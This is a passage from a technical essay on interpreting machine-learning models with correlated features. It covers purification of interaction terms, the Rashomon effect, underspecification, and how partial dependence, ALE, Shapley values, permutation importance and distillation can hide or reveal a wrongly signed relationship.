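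The GA2M's curve for age hardly changed after purification, while the boosted trees' curve changed noticeably. Blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, was harder because it took part in many interactions. Purification changed its curve substantially even in the GA2M, so the interaction terms had contained some of its main effect despite the precaution. The shape also depended on the weights. At levels near 50, a reader could draw different conclusions about risk from equal cell weights than from weights based on the patient records. The evidence is a set of plots without a measure of the size of the change, and nobody knows the true curve. The model's predictions were the same throughout, so a physician who objected to the original curve might have been objecting to an arbitrary division between main effects and interactions.

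Some purified curves were more jagged than the originals. Lengerich and colleagues infer that the irregularities had already been present in the interactions, where a reader of the main curves would not have seen them. In a model of California house prices, the unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude seemed to put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this peak, and the pattern then reflected Los Angeles and San Francisco.

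The same ambiguity can mislead researchers who study learning algorithms. Wright, Ziegler and König (2016) simulated several kinds of genetic interaction and found that random forests, which average many decision trees, were poor at capturing them. Lengerich and colleagues purified the simulated functions and found that the interaction was equally strong in every version that had one, but the main effects were three times as strong in the version labelled "synergistic" as in the one labelled "interaction only". Lengerich and colleagues suggest a more favourable reading, that forests find interactions more easily when the features involved also have strong main effects.

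Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale of the output. The product x1·x2 contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log(x1) + log(x2), does not. This issue is common in risk models because they usually add terms in log odds. If two conditions each add 1 to a low-risk patient's log odds, the second raises the probability by more than the first. A doctor who thinks in probabilities would say that the conditions make each other worse, even though the model has no interaction term.

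### Products, squares and spurious pairs

When two features are nearly equal, an interaction between them looks like a curved effect of one of them. In the two-feature example, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.99, the product x1·x2 has a correlation of about 0.995 with x1². If the true function is the product, a model that uses x1² instead, with its constant adjusted, has a mean squared error only 0.02 higher than the true function's. The model's plot shows a U-shaped effect of x1 and no effect of x2. At x1 = 2 and x2 = −2, the model predicts about 4, but the true value is −4.

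An additive model can do better still by using both squares. The part of x1·x2 that no sum of single-feature curves can reproduce has variance

(1 − r²)²/(1 + r²)

When a model multiplies two jointly normal features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, a sum of two curves, one for each feature, can reproduce part of the result. The variance left over after the best such fit is 1 for independent features, 0.45 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 0.0002 at 0.99. At 0.99, the interaction would be barely distinguishable from two curves, even with a very large dataset.

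In *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022) observed this confusion in explainable boosting machines (EBMs) at a correlation of only 0.5. They simulated outcomes from 10 features and gave the models 20 more that had no effect, half of them correlated with the first 10. In one simulation, the outcome depended on products such as x1·x2. The EBM learned a U-shaped curve for x18, which had no effect on the outcome. This makes sense because x18² tends to be high when x1·x2 is high, and an EBM fits its single-feature curves before it fits any pairs. Hu and colleagues propose a method that returns to the curves after fitting the pairs. In its second round, the method learned a nearly opposite curve for x18, which cancelled the first.

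Correlation also made the EBM pick some wrong feature pairs. In another simulation, with eight true interactions, it ranked all eight at the top when the features were independent. At a correlation of 0.5, two of the eight were missing from its top ten, even with 500,000 simulated cases. Those two had become weaker, and what Hu and colleagues call surrogate interactions had taken their places. A surrogate interaction is a pair that has no effect of its own but imitates a true pair. For example, x1·x3 can imitate x1·x2 when x2 and x3 are correlated.

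In the simulation with the false curve, the EBM's test error was 1.03, compared with 0.38 for the new method. An analyst with both models would have noticed the problem, but one with only the EBM would have had nothing to compare its error with. With yes-or-no outcomes, the methods ranked cases almost equally well, so even an analyst with both models would have had little warning from the scores. Hu and colleagues designed both the new method and the tests, but they knew the true functions, so the false curve and the missing pairs are verifiable errors.

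There is less evidence of spurious interactions in real data. Charran and Das Mahapatra (2023), in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, fitted EBMs to three credit datasets and reported that most of the interactions joined highly correlated, redundant features. They called an interaction spurious if one of its features ranked in the bottom 10 percent for importance by itself but the pair ranked in the top 10 percent. The three models had one, zero and two such interactions. This definition is questionable because a genuine interaction can join features that have no main effects. For example, if an outcome is 1 exactly when two independent fair binary features differ, neither feature has a main effect.

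In one of the models, a feature named "recoveries" appeared in all five of the strongest interactions. After Charran and Das Mahapatra removed redundant features with another algorithm and refitted the model, it appeared in only one. The new list is easier to read, but we can't tell whether it is more accurate because the true function is unknown.

### Interactions inside a neural network

A dense neural network, in which every unit can combine all the features, has no separate interaction terms to purify. Di Cecco measures its interactions from the outputs instead. The method takes two cases, swaps the value of one feature between them, and computes

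Q = F(first case) − F(first case after the swap) − F(second case after the swap) + F(second case)

If the swapped feature takes part in no interaction, its contributions cancel, as do those of the other features, so Q = 0. For x1 AND x2 with the cases (1, 1) and (0, 0), Q is 1. For the product x1·x2, Q is the difference in x1 between the cases times the difference in x2, while for x1² it is always 0. The more obvious measure, the derivative of the output with respect to both features, can miss strong interactions because many networks consist of flat pieces joined at edges, and this derivative is zero on each piece.

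Shapley values divide a prediction among the features, and Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) used them to derive a decomposition that includes interaction terms. If we fix the first case and average Q over all possible second cases, we get exactly the sum of the interaction terms that include the swapped feature. When those terms are zero for every feature, the usual Shapley values equal the shape functions of an additive model.

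For independent features this decomposition agrees with purification, and in the AND example it also gives 0.25 and −0.25. For the correlated version it gives 0.45 in the common cells and −0.05 in the rare ones, whereas purification gave 0.05 and −0.45. They differ because swapping combines values of x1 and x2 as if they were unrelated. The swap creates new combinations, although Di Cecco describes the measure as staying within the data because both original cases come from the dataset. Exchanging bedroom counts between two districts, for example, could produce one with many rooms per household and hardly any bedrooms. So Q can detect an interaction that the records barely support, and the result partly reflects how the network behaves on cases absent from its training data.

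Di Cecco also used the average of Q² as a penalty during training, on data from 20,433 Californian districts. A weak penalty reduced the average from 0.855 to 0.073, while the mean squared error on test data rose only from 0.370 to 0.378, so a model with far less interaction was nearly as accurate. Removing almost all of the remaining interaction raised the error to 0.470. Location probably accounts for much of that increase, because house prices depend on latitude and longitude together.

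Di Cecco drew a curve for each feature by varying it while holding the others at their means. The curves for median income and house age were almost the same with and without the penalty. Those for latitude and longitude kept changing shape as the penalty increased, until it was strong. When a network has interactions, holding the other features at different values produces different curves for the same network.

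The size of an interaction early in training poorly predicted whether it would survive the penalty, with an average rank correlation of 0.25 in 20 runs on four datasets. All of these experiments were small. The trade-off figures come from one dataset and a network with a single layer of 64 units, which Di Cecco trained three times at each setting. The broader comparison of methods used six small tabular datasets and three clinical ones.

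Di Cecco also fitted an additive model to the Californian data in four ways, including with neural networks and boosted trees, and compared the resulting shape functions. The curves agreed well where there were many districts and diverged only in the sparse tails. This suggests that the data determine the curve for most features. But average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, so the data determine the sum of their curves much better than either curve alone. Di Cecco concedes that the agreement on these two features may come as much from the methods' shared bias toward smooth functions as from the data.

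## Why does test accuracy not expose the fault?

Developers usually pick their test rows at random from the same records as the training rows, so both have the same correlations. Rival equations disagree on houses with many bedrooms and little floor area, but if those houses are rare in the records, they will be just as rare in the test set. Cross-validation repeats the split until every row has been tested, but the rows still come from the same records, so it has the same limitation.

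In the two-feature example, where the correlation is 0.99, the true function x1 + x2 and the rival 3x1 − x2 differ by more than the noise's standard deviation of 1 in only about 0.04 percent of cases. If the features were uncorrelated, the two functions would differ by that much in 72 percent of cases.

### How many test cases separate the two models?

Suppose an analyst has both models, scores them on the same test cases and averages the difference between their squared errors. Let D be the gap between the two predictions in one case and v its variance, which is 8(1 − r) at correlation r. The difference between the squared errors is D² − 2 × noise × D, which has mean v and variance 4v + 2v². For the expected difference to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a difference as real, the test set needs

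n = 16/v + 8 = 2/(1 − r) + 8

cases.

| Correlation | Expected gap in mean squared error | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | about 210 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | about 2,000 |

With 210 cases, the observed gap would still miss the threshold about half the time. Reaching it 80 percent of the time takes roughly twice as many cases. The analyst also has to test both models on the same cases, so that most of the noise cancels. If two teams use separate test sets, each team needs about 2,700 cases at a correlation of 0.99 and about 250,000 at 0.999.

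A coarser measure of accuracy makes the gap harder to see. If the models only have to predict whether y is positive, the true function is right in 85.2 percent of cases and the rival in 84.6 percent. Both then have to be tested on the same set of about 4,700 cases for the difference to reach two standard errors.

Many projects have test sets larger than that, so test accuracy can sometimes reveal an offsetting error. It fails to do so when the gap is too small for the test to detect or too small for the developer to care about. With 10,000 test cases, the gap of 0.08 is about 14 standard errors, so it is clearly real. But the developer sees an R-squared of 0.78 against 0.80, and may well choose the rival because it runs faster or came from a familiar tool.

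Usually the developer has no second model to compare. With only the rival model, they can see that it leaves 22 percent of the variance unexplained, but not that 2 points come from a wrong relationship and 20 from noise.

### Many good models

Breiman illustrated the Rashomon effect with linear regression. When choosing the best five-variable equation from 30 variables, there are about 140,000 possible subsets, and usually many of them come within 1 percent of the lowest error. He wrote out three such equations. The first and third share only x8, with a weight of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other, and the second shares no variables with either. These equations are illustrations with no named dataset, but he also described results from fitting real models. Removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He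 also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random initial weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that analysts who try to recover the process behind their data could not determine which model generated the data. As the table above shows, the extent to which this is true depends on how close the competing models are and how much data there is.

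The Rashomon set makes this dependence explicit, because someone has to choose the margin of error within which a model counts as good. In the two-feature example, linear models whose mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best, a margin of 10 percent, can have any weight on x1 from −1.24 to 3.24, while the sum of their two weights has to stay between 1.68 and 2.32. If we cut the margin to 0.01, the weight on x1 has to lie between 0.29 and 1.71. This excludes the rival model, and every remaining model has the right sign on both features. Whether the good models disagree about the sign here therefore depends entirely on the margin, and a margin of 0.01 is defensible only if there are enough data to resolve differences that small.

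### Importance across a whole set of models

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) proposes reporting how heavily good models can rely on a feature, instead of how heavily one model does. Model reliance is a model's expected error after randomly swapping the feature's values between cases, divided by its ordinary error. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not need the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling it doubles the error. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest ratio in the Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues find these two values by optimisation, without listing the models.

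Their formula for linear models gives these values in the two-feature example:

| Model | Mean squared error | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 (true) | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2x1 | 1.02 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| 3x1 − x2 (rival) | 1.08 | 17.6 | 2.8 |

With a margin of 0.1, model class reliance ranges from about 1 to about 20 for either feature. Some good models ignore the feature, and others predict poorly without it. A range this wide is a good reason not to trust the importance scores of a single model. But the measure can't detect a wrong sign. The rival's reliance on x2 is 2.8, close to the true function's 3.0, even though its weight on x2 is −1 instead of 1.

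Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which swaps a feature's values only between cases that match on the other features. It measures how much a model relies on information that only this feature carries. In the example, it gives 1.04 for the true function's reliance on x1 and 1.11 for the rival's. Both values are close to 1 because x1 contains very little information that x2 does not.

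They applied the main measure, model class reliance, to COMPAS, a proprietary tool whose scores US courts have used to judge the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The data covered 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Because outsiders could not inspect the tool, they fitted flexible models that predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending from age, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony, race and sex. They used 500 defendants to set up the models and the other 2,873 to measure reliance, with a margin of about 10 percent. For race and sex together, model class reliance was 1.00 to 1.56, so scrambling both would raise the error of any good model in the class by at most 56 percent. For the other three features it was 1.77 to 3.61. They concluded that race and sex played at most a modest role in the score, and a smaller one than the other features.

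This result applies to COMPAS only if the model class contains a good model that relies on race and sex, or on unmeasured proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does. Fisher and colleagues state this assumption, but outsiders cannot check it. The number of prior offences can also partly stand in for race where the police arrest some groups disproportionately, so a model can still use information about race after race itself is scrambled.

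The Rashomon set also changes with the sample. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from one artificial dataset of 124 cases. Each sample contained 124 cases drawn at random with replacement. The number of good models per sample ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. Good models' reliance on one feature, where 0 means no reliance, ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would conclude from the first sample that good models can do without the feature, but from the second that every good model needs it.

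Their remedy averages over the samples:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample and find every model in the class within the margin. They used small decision trees, for which software can list the whole set.
2. Compute the feature's importance in each of these models.
3. Record the share of the models in which it is at or below each possible value.
4. Repeat for many samples and average the shares.

The result is a distribution of importance instead of a range. In four simulations with known functions, the method separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, as did four older methods. It was better at estimating the size of the importance. Its intervals from a single training set contained the true function's importance on new data 95 percent of the time, while each of the other methods in that comparison missed it almost completely for at least one feature. But the simulations' definitions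 give no sign of correlated features, so they don't test the case that matters most here. The link to the true function also requires that models with nearly the right error have nearly the right importances. Donnelly and colleagues argue that this is realistic for linear and additive models. It holds in the two-feature example as the error gap shrinks to zero, but a gap of 0.08 is enough to raise the reliance on x1 from 3.0 to 17.6.

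Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict a high level of HIV activity in infected cells, using 14,614 cells from two donors and the 100 most predictive variables. The gene LINC00486 came first, with a 78.4 percent chance of having an importance above zero. This result is a reason to study the gene in the laboratory, as they propose, but they overstate it by calling it strong evidence that good models need the gene. The 78.4 percent figure leaves about a fifth of the weight on good models that gain nothing from the gene, and the range of importance included zero in 96.2 percent of the bootstrap samples.

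### Underspecification

Rashomon sets are hard to compute for neural networks, so researchers usually retrain the network and see what changes. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a team mostly at Google called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. The team retrained models with small arbitrary changes, confirmed that ordinary test scores stayed nearly the same, and then ran stress tests to check behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover.

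One case resembles the two-feature example. Geneticists predict traits from genetic variants, many of which are nearly collinear, so they commonly group the variants into clusters and keep one from each. The team built 1,000 linear models of eye pressure that differed in which variant represented each cluster. All of them performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Performance varied far more on participants whom the researchers classed as "non-British", and a model's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (a rank correlation of 0.135). The usual rule for choosing representatives did slightly better than random choice on the British test set and no better on the non-British one.

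The team also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. The models' accuracy averaged 75.9 percent on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

In a third case, a team used the health records of 703,782 US veterans to predict acute kidney injury. The team trained 15 networks, five seeds for each of three designs, and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the ordinary test. Doctors order extra blood tests, at unusual hours, for patients who worry them, so a network can predict injury partly from the hospital's routine instead of the patient's body. When the team shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis,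 the scores got worse and varied more. Two networks that differed only in their seeds reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that changed did so in only one of them. In a preliminary check, a network trained without the time of day predicted just as well on the ordinary test, so choosing networks by their accuracy on that test would not have favored one that ignored the clock.

Later work has built on these 2020 results. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between seeds to the statistics for comparing medical-imaging models. In its simulations, this raised the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. The test sizes calculated earlier leave out this variation because they compare two fixed functions. Finding out which of two training methods is better requires training each several times,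 and a larger test set cannot replace those repeated runs. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer prediction, describes a more direct check by Hinns and colleagues, who look for underspecification by comparing the explanations of models trained with the same procedure.

### What do disagreement and agreement prove?

If two models disagree about a relationship in the same population, at least one of them has it wrong. If they are also equally accurate, test accuracy can't identify which one. Such a disagreement is good evidence that the data do not determine the relationship at that level of accuracy. It doesn't show that the model in use is wrong about the relationship, or that a larger test could not settle the question.

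Retrained models can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the earlier case, the true function is 2x1, but ridge regression returns about 1.04x1 + 0.86x2. That solution is unique, so retraining on the same data with different seeds would return the same weights every time. Even if each model were trained on a new sample of 1,000 cases, the weight on x2 would average 0.86 with a standard deviation of only about 0.025, although x2 has no effect. With ordinary least squares, the weight on x2 would average zero, which is correct, but with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so an analyst who judged the methods by their stability would wrongly choose ridge regression.

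Neural networks can agree for a similar reason, since small initial weights favour splitting an effect equally between correlated features, whatever the seed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes its seed tests as conservative and predicts that also varying the optimiser, the initial weight scheme or the batch size would reveal a far larger set of equally good models.

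Retrained models will also share a confounded relationship. The kidney networks' scores varied after the change because of what training had not determined, but the general drop suggests a shared reliance on hospital routine. Comparing the networks with each other could reveal the variation but not the shared reliance.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models come from methods with different biases, or when someone has searched for a good model that disagrees and failed to find one. Model class reliance is such a search. It looks for the highest and lowest reliance on a feature among all the good models in a class, whereas retraining only samples the models that the training procedure returns. The result still applies only to that class. Fisher and colleagues simulated outcomes with curved effects and computed the range over linear models only. The intervals contained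 the true function's reliance as often as they should when the curvature was moderate, but too rarely when it was strong. Larger samples generally made the errors worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

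## What can explanations of a black box reveal?

Test accuracy barely distinguishes the rival model 3x1 − x2 from the true function x1 + x2, but anyone who can query a model can check how its output responds to each feature. Some post hoc explanations change one feature while holding the others fixed, and these immediately reveal the rival's wrong sign on x2. Others let correlated features move together, which makes the two models look almost identical. However, holding the other features fixed often means querying the model on combinations of values that never occur.

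### Curves for a single feature

A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction as one feature changes. To draw it for x2, an analyst sets x2 to the same value in every case, leaves the other features as recorded, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values of x2. In the two-feature example, x1 averages 0, so the rival's curve is the line −x2. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows a separate line for each case instead of the average. For the rival, these lines are parallel and slope down.

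A marginal plot averages the predictions only over cases whose recorded x2 is close to the value being plotted. Cases with x2 = 1 have an average x1 of 0.99, so the rival's average prediction for them is 3 × 0.99 − 1, or 1.97. For the true function, the average is 1.99. Both curves slope up steeply and look almost the same. The covariances that Haufe and colleagues recommend gave the same two numbers, because they also let x1 vary along with x2.

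Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), which hold the other features fixed but change the chosen feature only a little at a time. For x2, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the range of x2 into intervals that contain equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, compute the prediction with x2 at the upper end of the interval and subtract the prediction with x2 at the lower end, leaving x1 as recorded.
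3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval onwards, and shift the curve so that it averages zero.

Each difference compares two predictions at the same x1, so the effect of x1 cancels. The rival's prediction falls by the width of the interval every time, so the slope is again −1. For any additive model, both ALE and partial dependence return the model's own curves, up to a constant. ALE also needs fewer predictions. With 50 points on the curve, partial dependence needs 25 times as many.

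Partial dependence and ALE can disagree about models with interactions. If the model is x1·x2 and the features have correlation r, the partial dependence curve for x1 is flat, while the ALE curve is r(x1² − 1)/2. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful and advises against reading either without the interaction term. Read alone, the ALE curves can mislead. At a correlation of 0.99, the curves for x1 and x2 add up to almost exactly the product in typical cases, apart from a constant, so the interaction looks like two separate U-shaped effects.

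### Importance scores and Shapley values

Permutation importance measures how much shuffling one feature's values between cases raises a model's error. Fisher and colleagues' model reliance expresses the same comparison as a ratio. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected rise is proportional to the square of the feature's weight. Squaring removes the sign, so permutation importance, like model reliance, can't reveal a wrong sign.

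Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a model, they divide among the features the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. Revealing a case's features one at a time changes the expected prediction at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the change from revealing it, averaged over all possible orders.

The result depends on what we assume about the features not yet revealed. Interventional Shapley values draw them from the whole dataset, regardless of the features already revealed. Conditional Shapley values, which some papers call observational, draw them from cases that match the revealed features. "Interventional" refers to setting the model's inputs, and interventional values don't estimate what would happen if someone changed the real world.

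At (1, 1), the rival predicts 2, and the average prediction is 0. With interventional values, revealing x2 first changes the expected prediction from 0 to −1, and revealing it second changes it from 3 to 2. Both changes are −1, so x2 gets −1 and x1 gets 3. With conditional values, revealing x2 = 1 first raises the expected prediction from 0 to 1.97, because x1 is probably close to 1 as well. Revealing x2 second lowers the expected prediction from 2.01 to 2. These changes average 0.98, so x2 gets 0.98 and x1 gets 1.02.

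The table gives the results for x2 in three models. The third model, 2x1, does not use x2 at all.

| Explanation of x2 | x1 + x2 (true) | 3x1 − x2 (rival) | 2x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of partial dependence or ALE | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Slope of marginal plot | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| Interventional Shapley value at (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value at (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Rise in mean squared error after shuffling x2 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 0 |
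| Rise in mean squared error after redrawing x2 to fit x1 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |

The last row is a conditional version of permutation importance, which replaces x2 with a random value that is plausible given x1. This slightly improves the rival model's predictions, because the model uses the difference between the features with the wrong sign, and the new x2 contains less of that difference. A negative score is therefore a warning, but it is so small that it would take about 430 fresh test cases to reach two standard errors. A least-squares fit would give no warning on its training data, where Hooker and Mentch show that the score is positive for any nonzero weight.

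### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that interventional and conditional Shapley values are both legitimate because they are useful for different questions. Interventional values describe how a particular model computes its output. Conditional values also reflect which features carry information about that output, whether or not the model uses them.

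In one example, a linear model predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input. Its interventional Shapley value was therefore zero, but its conditional value was not, because body mass index is correlated with features the model used. The conditional value can be useful, for instance, to an auditor checking whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. It is misleading as a guide to how the prediction would respond to a change in body mass index alone, because the prediction would stay the same.

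In their second example, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. Some of this advantage was guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value equals the change from setting a feature to its average. The test also measured only the model's predictions, so applicants who changed their features in this order would get a better score but might be no more likely to repay.

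Conditional values did better than interventional values in a simulation based on gene activity in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues made a drug response depend on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave some credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. Interventional values improved similarly when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which adds a ridge-like penalty and spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

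Being true to the data is a disadvantage for finding a wrong relationship. The rival's conditional values at (1, 1) are 1.02 and 0.98, close to the correct contributions of 1 and 1, so they would reassure an auditor even though the model has the wrong sign on x2. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) draws the same distinction between explaining a model and exploring data, and describes a third approach that assigns credit using a causal graph of the features.

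### Combinations that never occur

The rival is linear, so it follows the same formula everywhere and we can query it at any point. A flexible model fitted to the same data might match 3x1 − x2 where the data lie and behave quite differently elsewhere. In the two-feature example, the gap between x1 and x2 exceeds 0.42, or three standard deviations, in about 0.3 percent of real cases, but in about 76 percent after we shuffle x2. Partial dependence and interventional Shapley values also evaluate the model at such rare combinations of feature values. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model includes both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling makes the analyst evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

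In one simulation, correlation between features distorted their rankings in black-box models. Only two of the ten features were correlated, at 0.9. Both had a true weight of 1, as did three of the independent features. In random forests and small neural networks trained on 2,000 cases, the correlated pair ranked above those three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The rankings were correct when all the features were independent, and linear models gave correct rankings in both settings.

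A smaller simulation shows why. The two features again had a correlation of 0.9, but the outcome was x1 plus a little noise, so x2 had no effect. The forest's predictions followed x1 where there were data, but they also changed with x2 in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low. Each tree predicts for an empty corner by averaging training cases from the nearest occupied region, which differs from the corner in x1 for some trees and in x2 for others. Shuffling x2 moves many cases into these corners, so x2 appears important. Neural networks' predictions in the corners instead vary widely from one trained network to the next.

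Partial dependence curves can be wrong even when the model predicts accurately. Apley generated outcomes from x1 + x2², with a correlation of about 0.97 between the features, and trained 50 small networks, each on a new sample of 200 cases. The networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. Their ALE curves were close to the true line and parabola every time, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

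The networks do give those predictions for those combinations, so I would not conclude that partial dependence is simply wrong. Whether the predictions matter depends on who will use the model. An agent who values ordinary houses will never need predictions for the corners with no data, but a homeowner who splits a bedroom without adding floor area may be moving towards one. Averaging over these corners can also hide a fault. If a network behaved like 3x1 − x2 near the data and like x1 + x2 elsewhere, its partial dependence curve for x2 would mostly slope up, because most of the queries are far from the data, while its ALE curve would slope down.

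ALE can still force a model to extrapolate. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) lists it, along with Shapley values, among the methods that do this, and proposes restricting how far a shuffle can move a case. The middle of an ALE curve deserves more trust than the ends, where the intervals are wider and the model has to extrapolate further. With 50 intervals in the two-feature example, the middle ones are about 0.05 wide, well within the usual gap between x1 and x2. With 1,000 cases, the outermost ones are typically more than 1 wide, over seven standard deviations of that gap.

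Another option, which Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) recommend in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, is to keep replacement values within the range of the real data, since models can behave unpredictably outside it. Their test draws many replacements for a feature given the others, and counts the feature as important in a case if the original output is extreme compared with the outputs after replacement. A correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false discoveries. Their example is an oncologist who checks a model's list of genes against the literature and could be misled by false positives among correlated genes. But restricting the replacements makes an offsetting error hard to find. If the replacements for x2 follow its real distribution given x1, the recorded value is usually unremarkable, and the test will rarely select x2 in either the rival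 or the true model.

Hooker and Mentch also tried retraining the model after removing or shuffling a feature. In their simulation, retraining and conditional replacement gave similar rankings, and both reduced the importance of the correlated pair because each feature could stand in for the other. In real data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature seemed important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining, probably because other weather and calendar columns carry much of the same information. For correlated features, Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling the pair together and then retraining. This measures the pair's joint importance, but it can't show how the model divides the effect between them.

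### Distillation into an additive student

An analyst can train a readable model to imitate a black box instead of querying the black box one feature at a time. This is called distillation, with the black box as the teacher and the readable model as the student. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) uses additive students, so the explanation is one curve per feature. The teacher's predictions label a set of cases, and the student learns the curves that minimise the average squared difference between its output and those labels. For yes-or-no outcomes, both models' outputs are in log odds. The labelled cases can be the original training data, so the student need not be trained on implausible combinations of feature values.

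Tan and colleagues distilled neural networks with two layers of 512 units into student models built from either boosted trees or splines (smooth piecewise curves). For comparison, they also turned partial dependence, Shapley values and gradients into additive models. The table shows each explanation's fidelity, measured as the typical gap (root mean squared error) between its predictions and the network's. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

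| Explanation | Bicycle rentals | Loan scores | Magic (public benchmark) | Pneumonia | FICO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with boosted trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Student with splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Shapley values | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

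The students had the best fidelity on all five datasets, by a wide margin on loans and a tiny one on FICO credit. Their training optimises fidelity, which gave them an advantage. They were also better or about equal at predicting the real outcomes, although the Shapley version was marginally ahead on pneumonia.

Even the most faithful student model can differ considerably from the network in its prediction for an individual. If the network gives a pneumonia patient a 10 percent risk of death, an error of 0.35 in log odds would change the figure to about 7 or 14 percent. Some of the error comes from interactions, which an additive student can only approximate.

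In a controlled test, Tan and colleagues trained a network on a version of the pneumonia data in which they had replaced blood oxygen and breathing rate with a few broad categories. The student saw only the original continuous values, yet its curves had steps in the expected places. This is good evidence that distillation can recover what a network has learned. But sudden steps are the kind of pattern a correlated feature is least able to reproduce, so the test did not cover the hardest case.

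The two-feature example is a harder case. Suppose the teacher is the rival, 3x1 − x2. Its predictions have a variance of 4.06, and their difference from x1 + x2 has a variance of only 0.08. A student that learned x1 + x2 would therefore reproduce 98 percent of the variance of the teacher's predictions but give x2 the wrong sign. If the teacher had instead learned the true function, x1 + x2, the student 3x1 − x2 would also reach 98 percent and would show a fault that the teacher doesn't have.

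A student fitted by plain least squares would not make this mistake, because the teacher's labels contain no noise and a few cases would determine both weights exactly. The risk comes from biases in the student's training method. With the ridge penalty of 0.1 used earlier, a student trained on the rival would be about 1.13x1 + 0.77x2, with a fidelity of 98.1 percent. Boosting that cycles through the features, the method used to train Tan and colleagues' tree students, would also start with two similar upward slopes and could stop before separating them.

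Fidelity on the original data is therefore weak evidence about individual curves when features are correlated. An analyst could label extra cases in which x1 and x2 vary independently. On those cases, x1 + x2 would reproduce only 20 percent of the variance in the rival's predictions, making the mismatch obvious. With a flexible teacher, though, these cases would again lie in the empty corners. As a separate test, the analyst can compare the student with an additive model of the real outcomes.

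### When do Shapley values match an additive model?

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows that if a black box is additive, interventional Shapley values recover its curves exactly, however strongly the features depend on each other. Plotting the Shapley value for x2 against x2 across many cases would trace the rival's line, −x2.

Scatter in an interventional Shapley plot is a useful sign that no single curve describes the feature's effect. If the model has interactions, Shapley values divide each interaction's contribution among the features involved, so the plotted points scatter around a curve instead of lying on it. In Bordt and von Luxburg's example of a nearest-neighbour model of income, the scatter in the plot for age disappeared once the explanation had separate terms for every combination of the ten features. A random forest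 on the same task relied on interactions among many features.

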